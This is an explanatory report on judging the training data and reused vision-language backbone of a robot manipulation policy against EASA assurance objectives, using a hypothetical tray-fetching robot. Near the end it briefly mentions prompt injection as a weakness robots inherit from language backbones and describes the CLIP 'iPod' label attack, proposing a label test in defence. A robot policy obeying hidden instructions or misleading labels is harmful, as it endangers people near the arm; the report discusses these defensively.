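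More variety does not help if the tasks have no camera angles in common. When the researchers increased the number of angles from two to ten but gave each task its own, success on new combinations of task and angle dropped to zero. They also fine-tuned π0 on one object seen from one angle and a second object seen from another. When they swapped the angles, it succeeded in 20% of trials. Adding a third object, recorded from both angles, raised success to 75%.

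That shortcut came from the fine-tuning data, and π0's large pretraining set did not prevent it. The tray company could make the same mistake by recording all its clear plastic trays in one room. DQR-6 helps by requiring at least two rooms and three operators for each level. Recording every tray type in all four rooms would be better and take only 20 combinations.

### How the training mixture differs from the stored data

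Because of sampling weights, *q* can differ from the distribution of the stored data. If source *i* has distribution *p*ᵢ and sampling weight *w*ᵢ, then

*q* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

Many developers choose the weights by judgement. Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, introduced an automatic method:

1. Rescale the actions in each source separately, so that differences in units don't distort the comparison.
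2. Train a reference policy on all the data, sampling each source according to its size, and stop before it starts to memorise any source.
3. Train a second policy while adjusting the weights. At each step, raise the weight of sources where this policy's error exceeds the reference policy's by the most.
4. Average the weights over the run and use them to train the final policy.

In symbols, the third step solves

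min over θ, max over *w*, of Σ *w*ᵢ[*L*ᵢ(θ) − *L*ᵢ(ref)],

where *L*ᵢ is the average error on source *i* and θ stands for the second policy's parameters. Subtracting the reference error matters because some recordings are too noisy for any policy to predict. Sima, Xue and Guo (2026), in *ProMix*, give an example. On a noisy source, both policies have an error of 0.90. On a learnable one, the reference has reached 0.50 and the second policy is at 0.60. A method that looked only at the second policy's error would favour the noisy source, while the difference points to the learnable one.

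The weights for one pool of 11 data sets show how much the choice can change:

| Source | Share of stored data | Experts' weights | Re-Mix weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (Google robot) | 40.9% | 26.8% | 42.5% |
| Kuka | 24.9% | 25.1% | 12.1% |
| Bridge (WidowX) | 22.7% | 27.5% | 19.9% |
| Toto | 3.4% | 4.1% | 16.3% |
| Jaco | 0.8% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Six others | 7.2% | 14.4% | 8.9% |

Policies trained with the Re-Mix weights did better on average than those trained with the experts' weights. But Hejna and colleagues suspect that Toto's share grew because its actions have an unusual distribution, and they don't think the increase is necessarily desirable.

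*ProMix* reduces the compute needed for the search by using a small model with 15 million trainable parameters, then applying the resulting weights to models of up to 7 billion. On 9,500 episodes divided into seven groups, average success rose from 68.4% to 76.2%, and success in the worst group rose from 51.4% to 68.5%. Average success was statistically indistinguishable from Re-Mix's, so the main advantage is using less compute, with 11 GPU-hours instead of 192 for the largest model.

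An assessor needs the actual weights in the training mixture, because descriptions such as "uniform" can mean different things. Hejna and colleagues call a mixture "uniform" when every recorded moment is equally likely to be drawn, while Sima and colleagues use the word when every group is equally likely, whatever its size. Weights can also change during training. *OpenVLA*'s published mixture lists DROID at 10%, but the last third of the run used no DROID data, so its share over the whole run was about 6.7% if all steps were the same size.

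Both methods aim for good performance across all the sources in the pool, without information about where the policy will be deployed. They do not try to make the pool resemble a particular robot. In the Re-Mix experiments, policies trained only on the pool failed on the researchers' own WidowX and Franka setups, even though the pool already included both types of arm. The researchers had to add 25 demonstrations for each of three tasks, at 5% of the mixture, before every policy achieved some success. If a new room and camera can make a policy fail on a familiar type of arm, the pool does not represent every robot of that type.

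### Three options for the tray company

The company could claim representativeness for its fine-tuning data alone and treat pretraining as a way of choosing the starting weights. This is compatible with EASA's guidance on transfer learning, in which an applicant adapts a model trained for another task. The guidance applies the data-management objectives to the new data and separate reuse objectives to the original model. The company can compare its 3,000 demonstrations with ten days of workshop logs, as DQR-7 requires. An assessor can check how closely the two match, but only on ten listed parameters and not on everything in the images. The comparison also does not show how the pretraining pool affects the policy.

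Alternatively, the developer could reweight or filter the pool to bring it closer to the workshop. The company can't do this itself because it has only the weights of the trained policy. Suppose that 500 of a million pooled demonstrations show a similar arm lifting trays from shelves, and the developer gives them half the total weight. A standard measure of how much data a weighted sample is really worth is

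*n*eff = 1/Σ *v*ⱼ²,

where *v*ⱼ is the share of the weight given to demonstration *j*. Here it comes to about 2,000, fewer than the company's own 3,000, and half the weight still belongs to unrelated recordings. No weighting can create images from the tray robot's cameras either. Filtering is more useful for removing unsafe or failed demonstrations, and for shrinking the amount that someone must inspect. In the Re-Mix experiments, a well-chosen quarter of the data gave nearly the same success rate as all of it.

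The company's remaining option is an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and measures the effect. If the web-trained backbone is available, the company can fine-tune it on the 3,000 demonstrations without the pooled robot data. Operators then alternate between the two policies without knowing which is running, using the same trays, positions and lighting. If the policy trained with the pooled data succeeds in 552 of 600 trials (92%) and the other in 510 of 600 (85%), the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 3 to 11 percentage points, which is solid evidence that the pooled data helps on this robot.

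Showing that the pooled data does no harm is much harder. With 30 trials at a given parameter level and success rates of 80% to 90%, the uncertainty in the difference is about 18 percentage points either way, so a serious weakness on high shelves could go unnoticed. Detecting a change in the rate of rare accidents takes even more trials. If the pooled data doubled the rate of knocking parts off the rack from 0.5% to 1%, the company would need about 4,700 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting it. An ablation also doesn't measure how closely the data from other robots resembles data from this one.

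The most defensible approach is to claim resemblance only for the fine-tuning data, use the ablation as evidence that data from other robots helps, and report how much harm the trials could have missed. Reweighting is a job for the developer, who can use it to improve the policy before the company buys it.

### Whether other robots' behaviour survives fine-tuning

An assessor could fairly object to calling pretraining a mere starting point. The company bought the pretrained policy because its starting weights affect the result, so it can't also argue that fine-tuning erases their influence. *OpenVLA* compares two versions of the same backbone fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, one with earlier robot training and one without. They performed differently even though fine-tuning could change every weight. In *EWAM*, two policies received identical fine-tuning data for a pouring task. The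 one pretrained on human recordings succeeded in six of ten trials, and the one pretrained on robot data succeeded in four. Ten trials per policy are weak evidence, but this result also suggests that pretraining affects the fine-tuned policy.

Some of what a policy learns in pretraining therefore survives fine-tuning. It could be harmless, such as better detection of object edges, or it could be a particular motion learned on another arm. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) notes that when large data pools improve performance, it is usually unclear whether movements, broader behaviour or just more robust vision has transferred. One robot's task can intrude on another's, as it did when the policies went for the Coke can in the spoon task. But nobody had fine-tuned those policies for the spoon task, so they don't show that the behaviour would have persisted after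 fine-tuning.

There is also some evidence that fine-tuning data overrides pretraining. When π0 made mistakes after fine-tuning on the two objects, it performed the wrong task from the new data rather than a behaviour from its pretraining. However, the experiment involved few tasks, and the researchers were not looking for older behaviours. Together, the studies make it likely that general skills survive fine-tuning, but they don't show how often unwanted motions do.

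EASA's RU-03 asks the applicant to analyze the unused functions of a reused model and deactivate them. The tray robot's policy may have learned to pour, wipe and open drawers, but there is no list of these abilities and no way to switch each one off. The company can restrict instructions to a few approved sentences and use conventional software to limit where the arm can go and how fast. It can also test for behaviors left over from earlier training by placing drinks cans, cups and cloths among the clutter on the rack. If the gripper reaches for none of them in 200 trials, the company can say with 95% confidence that it would do so in less than about 1.5% of trials with those objects in that setting.

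## Measuring how much of the input space the data covers

Fine-tuning data can closely match ordinary work and still leave much of the ODD uncovered, because most ordinary work happens in a few familiar conditions. The tray company also has to check which conditions its 3,000 demonstrations and 600 trials include.

### Boxes, pairs and triples

The grid of boxes that EASA suggests for checking completeness is far too large to fill here. The company's table has ten parameters with five levels each, which gives

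5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 boxes.

Even if 3,000 demonstrations each fell in a different box, they would cover only 0.03% of the boxes. Recording one 40-second demonstration for every box would take more than 12 years of continuous arm movement.

The result also depends on how finely the company divides each range. With two levels per parameter, there would be only 1,024 boxes, and the same 3,000 demonstrations could fill them all. The company therefore has to justify the width of each level, for example by showing that the policy behaves similarly throughout that level.

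Counting combinations of two or three parameters is more practical. Ten parameters with five levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,125. The same parameters form 120 triples with 125 combinations each, for a total of 15,000.

| What the data must include | Combinations | Filled by one demonstration | Fewest configurations that include them all |
|---|---|---|---|
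| Every level | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Every pair of levels | 1,125 | 45 | Between 29 and 36 |
| Every triple of levels | 15,000 | 120 | Between 145 and 185 |
| Every box | 9,765,625 | 1 | 9,765,625 |

A configuration is one setting of all ten parameters. It covers only one of the 25 combinations for each pair of parameters, so the company needs at least 25 configurations to cover all pairs and, likewise, at least 125 to cover all triples. These minimums are achievable with up to six parameters. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives the ranges in the table for ten parameters. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the exact minimum is generally unknown, but the company can use a published set of 36 configurations to cover all pairs.

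If the demonstrations cover every pair of conditions, the company has at least one recording of each pair, such as a clear plastic tray in dim light. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) cites studies in which one or two parameters caused most software failures, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. This gives testers of conventional software a good reason to stop at small combinations, but the pattern may not hold for a learned policy. A set of 36 configurations can include at most 4,320 triples, or 29% of them, so it could easily miss a failure that needs three conditions together, and even a set that covers every triple could miss one that needs four.

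Coverage also measures only whether a combination is present. The company could cover every pair with 36 demonstrations and record the other 2,964 in a single box. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learned component may fail only some of the time, so one trial per combination is weak evidence. For 95% confidence that the policy succeeds at least 90% of the time in a given combination, the company needs 29 trials without a failure, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Doing this for every pair takes at least 25 × 29 = 725 trials, more than the 600 it ran, and doing it for every triple takes at least 3,625.

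Total coverage can be high even when the data has a serious gap. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues with four two-valued parameters, the tests include 19 of 24 value pairs, or 79%, but only half the combinations for one pair of parameters. The effect is stronger with ten parameters. If the operators recorded each tray type at only one lighting level, the data would include 5 of the 25 combinations of tray and lighting. If the data were complete for every other pair of parameters, total coverage would still be 1,105 out of 1,125, or 98.2%. A policy trained on this data could learn to choose its grip from the brightness of the image. The company should therefore report coverage for its worst-covered pair of parameters along with the total.

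The company should also say what it counted as covering a pair. LM-16 doesn't mention parameter values, so on the loosest reading a single trial covers all 45 pairs of parameters, because every trial has some value for each parameter. Another objective, IMP-12, requires the same pair coverage in the evaluation of the complete learned component, so the company can't rely only on tests made before it converted the policy to run on the robot's own computer.

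### Comparing demonstrations, trials and daily work

Many of the 1,125 pairs may never occur in the workshop. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure that compares two data sets with each other instead of with every possible combination. Let *W* be the set of pairs that appear in the workshop log and *D* the set that appears in the demonstrations. The difference is

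|*W* \ *D*| / |*W*|,

the proportion of pairs in the log that are missing from the demonstrations. If the log contains 640 pairs and 16 of them are missing, the result is 2.5%. The list of 16 is more useful than the percentage, because the company can record exactly those conditions. The same calculation with trials in place of demonstrations finds conditions that the robot meets at work but that nobody has tested.

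Cody and colleagues tested the measure on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images, then tested it on 1,000 other upright images and on all 10,000 images rotated by up to 90 degrees. Each image had four factors: the digit, whether its shape contained a closed loop, its average brightness, and its region in a map produced by a second network. As the rotation increased, accuracy fell from 99% to 17%, and the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images rose steadily from 0 to 28%. A developer would more naturally use the reverse difference, the share of pairs in the new data that the training data lacks, but it varied between 5% and 10% with no clear trend.

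The measure worked better for sorting individual images. At 45 degrees, the network correctly identified 49% of images whose pairs had all appeared in training, and 18% of images with at least one new pair. At 90 degrees, the figures were 21% and 9%. New pairs were therefore a useful warning of difficulty, but the network still got most of the fully covered images wrong. The results also depended heavily on the choice of factors. When the researchers left out the map region, the only factor that responded much to rotation, they found no link between coverage and error.

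### Measures based on images, neurons and kinds of change

Ten numbers describe a workshop image poorly. To compare whole images, an engineer can pass each one through a trained vision network, which converts it into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes should have similar embeddings. The company could proceed as follows:

1. Compute embeddings for images from the demonstrations and from the workshop log.
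2. For each logged image *x*, find the distance *d*ₖ(*x*) to its *k*-th nearest demonstration image, using only one image from each episode because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
3. Leave out one of the four training rooms, and set a limit *r* that includes 95% of that room's images when compared with the other three.
4. Report the proportion of logged images for which *d*ₖ(*x*) ≤ *r*.

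An image beyond the limit may reveal something missing from the ODD table, such as a reflective floor. But an embedding can't show how much a tray weighs, and its regions can be a crude guide to coverage. When Cody and colleagues counted every image in a region as uncovered if any image there had a new pair, the accuracy gap between covered and uncovered images at 45 degrees shrank from 31 percentage points to 16. At 75 and 90 degrees, the network did slightly better on the images counted as uncovered.

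EASA's distribution discriminator estimates whether a whole data set comes from the right distribution. To check it, the company could give it batches of images from ordinary days, which it should accept, and batches from a workshop with a fault, such as a camera 8 mm out of place, which it should reject. If it rejects all of 59 independent batches with that fault, the company can say with 95% confidence that it would accept fewer than 5% of such batches. It could still accept batches with a fault that nobody tested. And since ordinary work contains few edge cases, the discriminator can accept a data set that has almost none.

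Neuron coverage is the proportion of a network's internal units that at least one test input activates beyond a chosen threshold. It imitates the software practice of checking that tests have run every line of code. Li, Ma and colleagues reported in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that such coverage did not correlate with the number of misclassified natural inputs in a test set. Cody and colleagues say their digit results refute this, but they measured coverage of the data, not of the neurons. Their results therefore don't answer the objection, and the company has little reason to use neuron coverage.

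STAR-Gen, a taxonomy for robot policies that Gao, Belkhale and colleagues proposed in 2025, groups changes to a task by whether they affect what the robot sees, what the instruction means or how the robot has to move. It is useful for checking whether the list of parameters leaves out a kind of change, though it doesn't produce a coverage score. The company's ten parameters include changes to what the robot sees, such as lighting, and to how it has to move, such as shelf height, but none to the instruction.

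| Measure | What it needs | How someone could inflate the result |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Every parameter value for every recording | Make the levels wider |
| Pairs and triples | The same, with a list of impossible combinations | Call difficult combinations impossible |
| Difference between data sets | The same values for both data sets | Log only quiet, ordinary days |
| Embedding distance | Images and a trained vision network | Raise the limit, or pick a network that ignores small shifts |
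| Distribution discriminator | Suitable and unsuitable batches, without labels | Use unsuitable batches that are obviously wrong |
| Neuron coverage | The policy's weights and internal activity | Feed it noise or distorted images |
| STAR-Gen | A reference task and changes to it | Choose the mildest change of each kind |

### What a table of starting conditions leaves out

The company can add its approved instructions as an eleventh parameter. Five instructions would bring the number of pairs to 1,375. But an instruction can appear with every lighting level and still not influence the policy. If operators always took the nearest tray, whatever the instruction, the policy could learn to do the same. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies tested under altered conditions tended to ignore the instruction. The demonstrations therefore need identical layouts with different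 instructions, so that only the words determine which tray is correct.

Testing instructions is laborious because each one needs its own rule for what counts as correct. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, 2026) describes a method that avoids some of this work by changing an input and comparing the new movement with the original. For the tray robot, rewording "fetch the steel tray" should barely change the movement, while changing "steel" to "plastic" should send the arm elsewhere. In tests on five policies and two simulated robots, the method found various failures, including some in which the robot completed the task. However, it can miss an error that both movements share.

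The table doesn't record the order of events, so it can't show how well the data covers histories. The company could record the person's distance level when the arm sets off and again when the gripper closes, which gives 25 possible transitions to count. The length of an action chunk also matters. π0 can output up to 50 actions at once, as Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*. If the tray robot carried out all 50 at ten per second, it would move for five seconds without responding to a new image.

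Camera images don't show some contact states. A tray that sits freely on the shelf can look exactly like one whose rim has caught under the upright. Readings from the wrist force sensor can distinguish the two, so the company can count free, seated, slipping and snagged contacts separately. But if the policy doesn't receive those readings, recording more snagged trays won't solve the problem, because the policy would get the same input in both cases while the correct actions differ. The company would have to add the sensor to the policy's inputs or let separate software stop the lift.

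The policy's mistakes also create states that didn't occur in the operators' demonstrations. For example, a tray can hang from one corner of the gripper while all ten parameters are in range. To find these states, the company can compare each moment of its trials with the most similar moments in the demonstrations, using joint positions and forces as well as images. It has to repeat the comparison after retraining the policy.

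*VLAMotor* (2026) is a test generator that searches for scenes in which a policy fails. Across three policies and four tasks, 1,108 of its 1,200 tests produced failures. This shows how many failures a fixed list of scenes could miss, but it doesn't estimate how often the policies fail in ordinary use, because the generator looked for failures. Compared with an earlier tool, VLATest, VLAMotor improved coverage of the robot's trajectories by 18.93% but failure detection by only 6.76%.

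### Whether coverage predicts performance

The best case for coverage comes from experiments that varied where people collected data. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 real-robot trials. Performance in new places and with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects. If *N* is the number of environments and *S* the policy's score as a fraction of the maximum, the relationship has the form

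1 − *S* ≈ *aN*⁻ᵇ,

where *a* and *b* depend on the task. With *b* = 0.5, for example, four times as many environments would halve the shortfall. Once each environment had enough demonstrations, adding more there made little difference.

The tray company has 750 demonstrations from each of four rooms, so this result suggests it should have used more rooms. The company couldn't have found this problem by measuring pair coverage, because "room" isn't one of the ten parameters. The experiments used single-task policies, and a pretrained policy may need fewer rooms, but the company has no evidence that four are enough.

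Results from simulation are more mixed. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight VLA policies on collision-free demonstrations at two difficulty levels and withheld a third level from training. In one group of tasks, the third level presented objects in unfamiliar orientations. π0.5's success rate fell from 59.3% at the second level to 35.3% at the third, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 79.3% to 1.3%. In another group, the third level required the robot to avoid unfamiliar objects held in unfamiliar hand positions, and π0.5's success rate fell only from 58.7% to 51.3%. Gaps in the training data were therefore much more damaging in some dimensions than in others, and counting the missing conditions would not have shown which.

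A policy can also succeed in situations its training data doesn't cover. When the researchers removed all the obstacles from a scene, a situation absent from training, π0.5 took a direct path instead of repeating the detours in its demonstrations.

Cui and colleagues found that π0.5 improved slightly when trained on 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50. Success rose from 48.9% to 51.3%, and collisions fell from 12.7% to 10.0%. They credit broader coverage, but the amount of data and its variety increased together. Their usual protocol gives only 150 runs (five tasks, ten trials and three seeds), so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

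The conclusion can depend on which outcome is measured. In the same benchmark, moving objects to new positions lowered π0.5's success rate only from 58.0% to 56.3% but raised its collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%. A company that measured only success would conclude that its data covered layout well enough.

Broad coverage of test scenes is of limited value for a safety case if the tests can't detect unsafe movements. VLATest generates scenes by varying conditions such as lighting, camera position and distracting objects, but it judges success from where the objects end up, so it can miss unsafe movements along the way. When Valle and colleagues examined runs that it had marked as successful, they found collisions, repeated drops and some successes that looked like luck. In their main study, experts graded 908 successful runs by three policies, and the quality varied widely.

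Together, these studies support using coverage to decide what to record and test next, but not converting a coverage percentage into an expected success rate.

### A procedure for the tray company

EASA's MLEAP project found no single method sufficient, so the company needs several, in an order that makes it hard to adjust the criteria afterwards:

1. Before examining the data, fix the levels, the impossible combinations, the embedding network and every threshold. Give a physical reason for each exclusion. If a deep steel tray weighs 1.5 kg empty, for example, it can't have a loaded weight below 1 kg.
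2. Count the levels, pairs and triples in the demonstrations. For each pair, also report the number of episodes, rooms and operators.
3. Compare the demonstrations and the trial plan with the workshop log, and list the missing combinations. When filling gaps, record ordinary variations around them too. In the digit experiments, fine-tuning only on images with new pairs brought no improvement.
4. Have someone inspect the logged images that lie furthest from the demonstrations, and add any missing parameter to the ODD.
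5. Run the trials, recording unsafe movements and contact states as well as success.
6. Check whether the policy did worse in poorly covered conditions. If it didn't, the chosen parameters may not be the ones that matter.

The fifth step needs a plan because random variation would leave gaps. The 12 edge levels in the ODD table form 64 pairs between different parameters. If each edge level appears in the minimum 30 of 600 trials, independently of the others, a given pair has about a 22% chance of never appearing together, so the company should expect to miss about 14 of the 64 pairs.

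It could instead run each of the 36 pair-covering configurations five times (180 trials) and each of the 64 pairs of edges three times (192 trials), leaving out impossible combinations. In the edge trials, the other eight parameters should stay at ordinary values. Four trials with all ten parameters at an edge would include all 64 pairs, but nobody would know which condition caused a failure.

The remaining 228 trials can follow the mix of conditions in the workshop log. If no tray or part falls in these trials, the company can say with 95% confidence that one would fall in fewer than about 1.3% of ordinary movements. The other 372 trials are meant to find weaknesses. Three trials of a pair of edges can expose a frequent failure but not a rare one.

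### When an assessor should reject a coverage claim

The assessor should ask for the table of counts behind any percentage, then reject the claim in any of these cases:

- The company chose the levels or exclusions after seeing the data, or can't give a reason for them.
- It counted frames. At ten frames a second, 3,000 demonstrations of 40 seconds contain 1.2 million images, but they are still 3,000 episodes from four rooms.
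- It gave only a total, and the counts show that two parameters always changed together.
- It filled gaps with pooled recordings from other robots that lack the parameter values or show a different arm and camera.
- It found a novelty, in the sense that Kaakai and colleagues use the word, and left the ODD unchanged. If the robot fails on reflective floors and the table has no entry for floors, full coverage of the table doesn't answer the problem.
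- It used coverage of the demonstrations as evidence that the policy works, without trials in the same conditions.
- It measured coverage of the policy's own mistakes on an earlier version of the policy.

Some rejections are easy to resolve. If the company has too little evidence for clear plastic trays below 300 lux, it can remove that combination from the ODD. The robot already reads the tray's barcode and measures the light before the arm moves, so conventional software can block the task. A shortage of rooms in the data is harder to fix, because no sensor can detect whether a new room differs from the first four in a way that matters.

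## Handling a vision-language model whose training data cannot be inspected

The tray company can count the gaps in its own recordings but not in the web data used to train its policy's backbone, which neither the company nor, in most cases, the policy's developer has seen. EASA's rules on reused models still require an applicant to account for the backbone.

### The learned parts of one open policy

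*OpenVLA* dates from 2024, which is old for this field, but its developers documented it unusually well. If the tray robot's policy has the same design, each camera image passes through two vision encoders, networks that turn patches of an image into lists of numbers. A small network called the projector converts those numbers into input for a language model, which combines them with the instruction and produces the action.

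| Training stage | What it contributes | What the public knows about the data |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP vision encoder | Links what an image shows to words | Open weights, no public data; probably images and text from the web |
| DINOv2 vision encoder | Captures spatial detail | Open weights, no public data; probably images from the web |
| Llama 2 language model | Interprets the instruction and produces the output | Open weights, no public data; probably text from the web |
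| Joint vision-language training | Teaches the parts to work together | About one million samples from open data sets |
| Robot training | Turns images and instructions into actions | 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, with a published mixture |
| Fine-tuning for the tray robot | Adapts the policy to this arm and workshop | 3,000 demonstrations, all held by the company |

The first three rows account for nearly all of the policy's weights. The encoders have about 600 million parameters and the language model has seven billion, while the projector is tiny. Later training changed these weights, but nobody outside the original developers can trace their starting values to data. Some samples in the fourth row are answers written by GPT-4, a closed model, so that row is also less open than it looks.

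Some newer policies are harder to document. LingBot-VLA 2.0 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1, both from 2026, learned from the kind of very large robot collection that is mostly private, so a company that adapted one of them might be unable to inspect either the robot recordings or the web data. MolmoAct2, also from 2026, drew on public community recordings, which makes its robot data easier to check.

### Which of EASA's rules apply

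EASA has three objectives for reused models. Under RU-01, the applicant assesses whether the model suits its new use, including the licence and the development level that the new use needs. Under RU-02, the applicant analyzes the model's functions to confirm that they suit the component's requirements and architecture. RU-03 covers functions that the new use doesn't need.

Which of the remaining objectives apply depends on whether the applicant retrains the model. An applicant that uses an off-the-shelf model as supplied has to build only one data set, the test set. Nearly the full list of objectives applies to transfer learning, which includes the tray company's fine-tuning.

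| Subject | Off-the-shelf model | Transfer learning | What the tray company can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain and requirements (DA-02 to DA-10) | Apply, with data requirements for the test set | Apply | Its own ODD and requirements |
| Data management (DM-01 to DM-07) | Apply to the test set only, with no division into three sets | Apply, with a possible exemption for feature engineering | Records for its demonstrations and trials |
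| Training plans (LM-02) | Does not apply | Applies | Its fine-tuning plan |
| Training records and analysis (LM-03 to LM-08, LM-11) | The supplier's documents can satisfy them | Apply | Records of fine-tuning only |
| Model tests (LM-09, LM-10, LM-12 to LM-15) | Apply, unless the supplier delivers a version already verified on a target platform | Apply | Its own trials |
| Conversion to the robot's computer (IMP-01 to IMP-05) | Apply only if the applicant has to convert the model | Apply | Its own conversion records |

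Skipping fine-tuning would not solve the company's problem. An off-the-shelf model has a shorter list of objectives, but the seven on training records and analysis apply again if the supplier's documents are insufficient, which is usually the case for a web-trained backbone.

EASA's wording on transfer learning also covers only one step, from the original model to the adapted one. The tray policy took three steps. The encoders and language model became a vision-language model, which became a robot policy, which the company then fine-tuned. If the company assesses only the policy it bought, the documentation will look adequate because it lists the robot data sets and their sampling weights. The missing records are those for the earlier models, so an assessor should ask for the records of every model in the chain.

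The developer would then still be unable to provide three things. The first is RU-01's comparison of operating domains, because a model trained to predict web text never had an operating domain in EASA's sense. The second is evidence that the training can be repeated. OpenVLA's robot training took 64 GPUs for 14 days, so a well-funded developer could run it again and compare the results, but nobody can repeat the earlier stages without their data. The third is what RU-03 requires, which is hard even to interpret for a backbone.

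### What deactivating a function would mean

In conventional software, an unused function usually has a definite place in the code, so an engineer can remove the calls to it and then show that no input reaches it. EASA's example for RU-03 is a complex model in which the applicant uses only some functions and switches off the others. Switching off a function makes sense for a vision product with separate outputs for detecting people and reading signs, because the applicant can disconnect one output.

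A backbone has no such divisions. The weights that help it recognise a cup also help it recognise a tray. Write *f*(*x*; θ) for the policy's output on input *x* with weights θ. To deactivate cup-handling, an engineer would need new weights θ′ such that

*f*(*x*; θ′) = *f*(*x*; θ) for every tray-moving input *x*,

while the policy no longer acts on cups. But the tray robot's ODD allows up to four loose objects near the tray, and one of them may be a cup. The robot has to recognise that cup well enough to avoid it. The ability to see cups is therefore in use, even though the ability to pick them up is not, and no list of weights separates the two.

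The company can restrict some of the network's inputs and outputs. *OpenVLA* represents each part of an action as one of 256 bins, and replaces the 256 least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary with these bins. Software can reject every other entry, which guarantees that the policy never outputs ordinary text. This filter doesn't remove the associations the model learned from text, and these still affect its choice among the 256 entries.

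Li and colleagues include unlearning among the defences for VLA policies. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose an unwanted behaviour, so the company could use it if the arm kept reaching for cups. Tests afterwards could show that the behaviour had become rare in the tested scenes, but they couldn't show that it was deactivated in the sense used for conventional code, where no input would trigger it.

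The most defensible answer to RU-03 is a list of controls with evidence for each: approved instructions, permitted outputs, limits on the arm's movement, and tests for any unused behaviour that remains. The company should say that these controls keep the model's unused functions contained, and ask the assessor to accept this difference from what RU-03 requires.

### What a policy inherits

The backbone contributes useful knowledge as well as risk. OpenVLA compares policies trained from three backbones in smaller, preliminary experiments on one robot data set. The LLaVA and IDEFICS-1 policies did about equally well when the scene contained a single object. When the robot had to choose the object named in the instruction, the LLaVA policy's success rate was 35 percentage points higher, averaged over five tasks. The Prismatic policy's success rate was roughly 10 points higher than LLaVA's on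 both kinds of task.

The tray robot chooses the named object when it fetches the plastic tray and leaves the steel one. This ability can depend heavily on the vision-language model, the part of the policy whose training data is least well documented. The experiment doesn't show that the web data caused the difference in performance, because the backbones also differed in design, and the developers attributed Prismatic's gain to its pair of vision encoders.

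The evidence on inherited faults is weaker. Li and colleagues warn that web-scale training exposes a model to bias, misinformation and harmful content, and that a robot inherits the known weaknesses of its language backbone. One is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in the material a model processes. These are plausible routes for faults, but an assessor can't tell from them how often a fault in the backbone affects the arm's movements.

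Web-trained vision models can misidentify an object because of text attached to it. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classified the apple as an iPod. SigLIP learns in a similar way, and workshop trays often have printed labels. To test for this weakness, the company could put "STEEL" labels on plastic trays and ask the robot for the steel one. If the gripper goes to the real steel tray in all of 120 independent trials, the company can say with 95% confidence that such labels mislead the policy less than about 2.5% of the time in those conditions.

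It is unclear how much of the backbone survives fine-tuning. OpenVLA was trained on its robot data for 27 passes, whereas language models typically make one or two passes through theirs. The paper also reports that retraining the vision encoders was crucial, possibly because the originals missed fine spatial details needed for precise control. These findings suggest that robot training changes the backbone considerably. But the three backbones still produced different policies after training on the same robot data, so fine-tuning did not erase their influence.

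A developer with both versions could train a simple classifier on each network's internal activity and test whether it can still identify, say, the material of a tray. If it can, the information is present, although the policy may not use it. Counting the changed weights wouldn't show whether the information survived, because changing a few weights can alter behaviour completely, while small changes to many can leave it intact.

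### Backbones with published data

The most direct remedy is to choose a backbone whose training data is public. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Molmo, a family of vision-language models, along with the image descriptions and questions it collected for training. One version uses OLMo, a language model whose training text is also public. Ai2 also released robot data with MolmoAct, its 2025 robot policy.

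Even so, part of Molmo remains closed, because its vision encoder is OpenAI's CLIP, and OpenAI never published CLIP's training images. Researchers at Meta have shown that a similar encoder can be built from public web data, so a developer who needed a fully documented policy could replace CLIP and repeat the later training. The applicant should check the training data for each learned part, because a model described as open may contain an older model whose training data was never published.

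Even if the training data were public, nobody could read all of it. At five tokens a second, one person would need more than 12,000 years to read two trillion tokens, the amount Meta reported for Llama 2. But an assessor could search public data for images of clear plastic trays, count how many descriptions confuse wire mesh with solid metal, or check whether it includes photographs of the test objects, which affects how independent the tests are. The search would not show how the policy behaves, but it could suggest what to test.

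An open-data backbone may also be less capable than the best closed one. The company could then have better records of the training data but a tray robot that picks the wrong tray more often, so it should compare both backbones in the same trials before choosing.

### What EU training-data summaries would add

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. According to EUbusiness, the European Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose AI model as one that was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

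A common estimate for the computation used to train a language model is

6 × parameters × tokens.

For the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, this gives 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²², just under the threshold. Vision encoders such as SigLIP and DINOv2 don't generate language, images or video, so on their own they fall outside the definition regardless of how much computation was used to train them. An applicant could therefore build a policy like OpenVLA from parts that individually need no summary.

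Larger and newer backbones will usually have a training-data summary. In the Commission's template, developers list the main data collections and, for data scraped from the web, the most heavily used domains. From this the tray company might learn that its backbone's developer had scraped a supplier's catalogue of workshop equipment. It wouldn't learn how many photographs showed clear trays, whether the captions were correct, or how often training used them. The summary helps identify the data's origin and possible copyright problems but provides almost no information about its completeness or accuracy.

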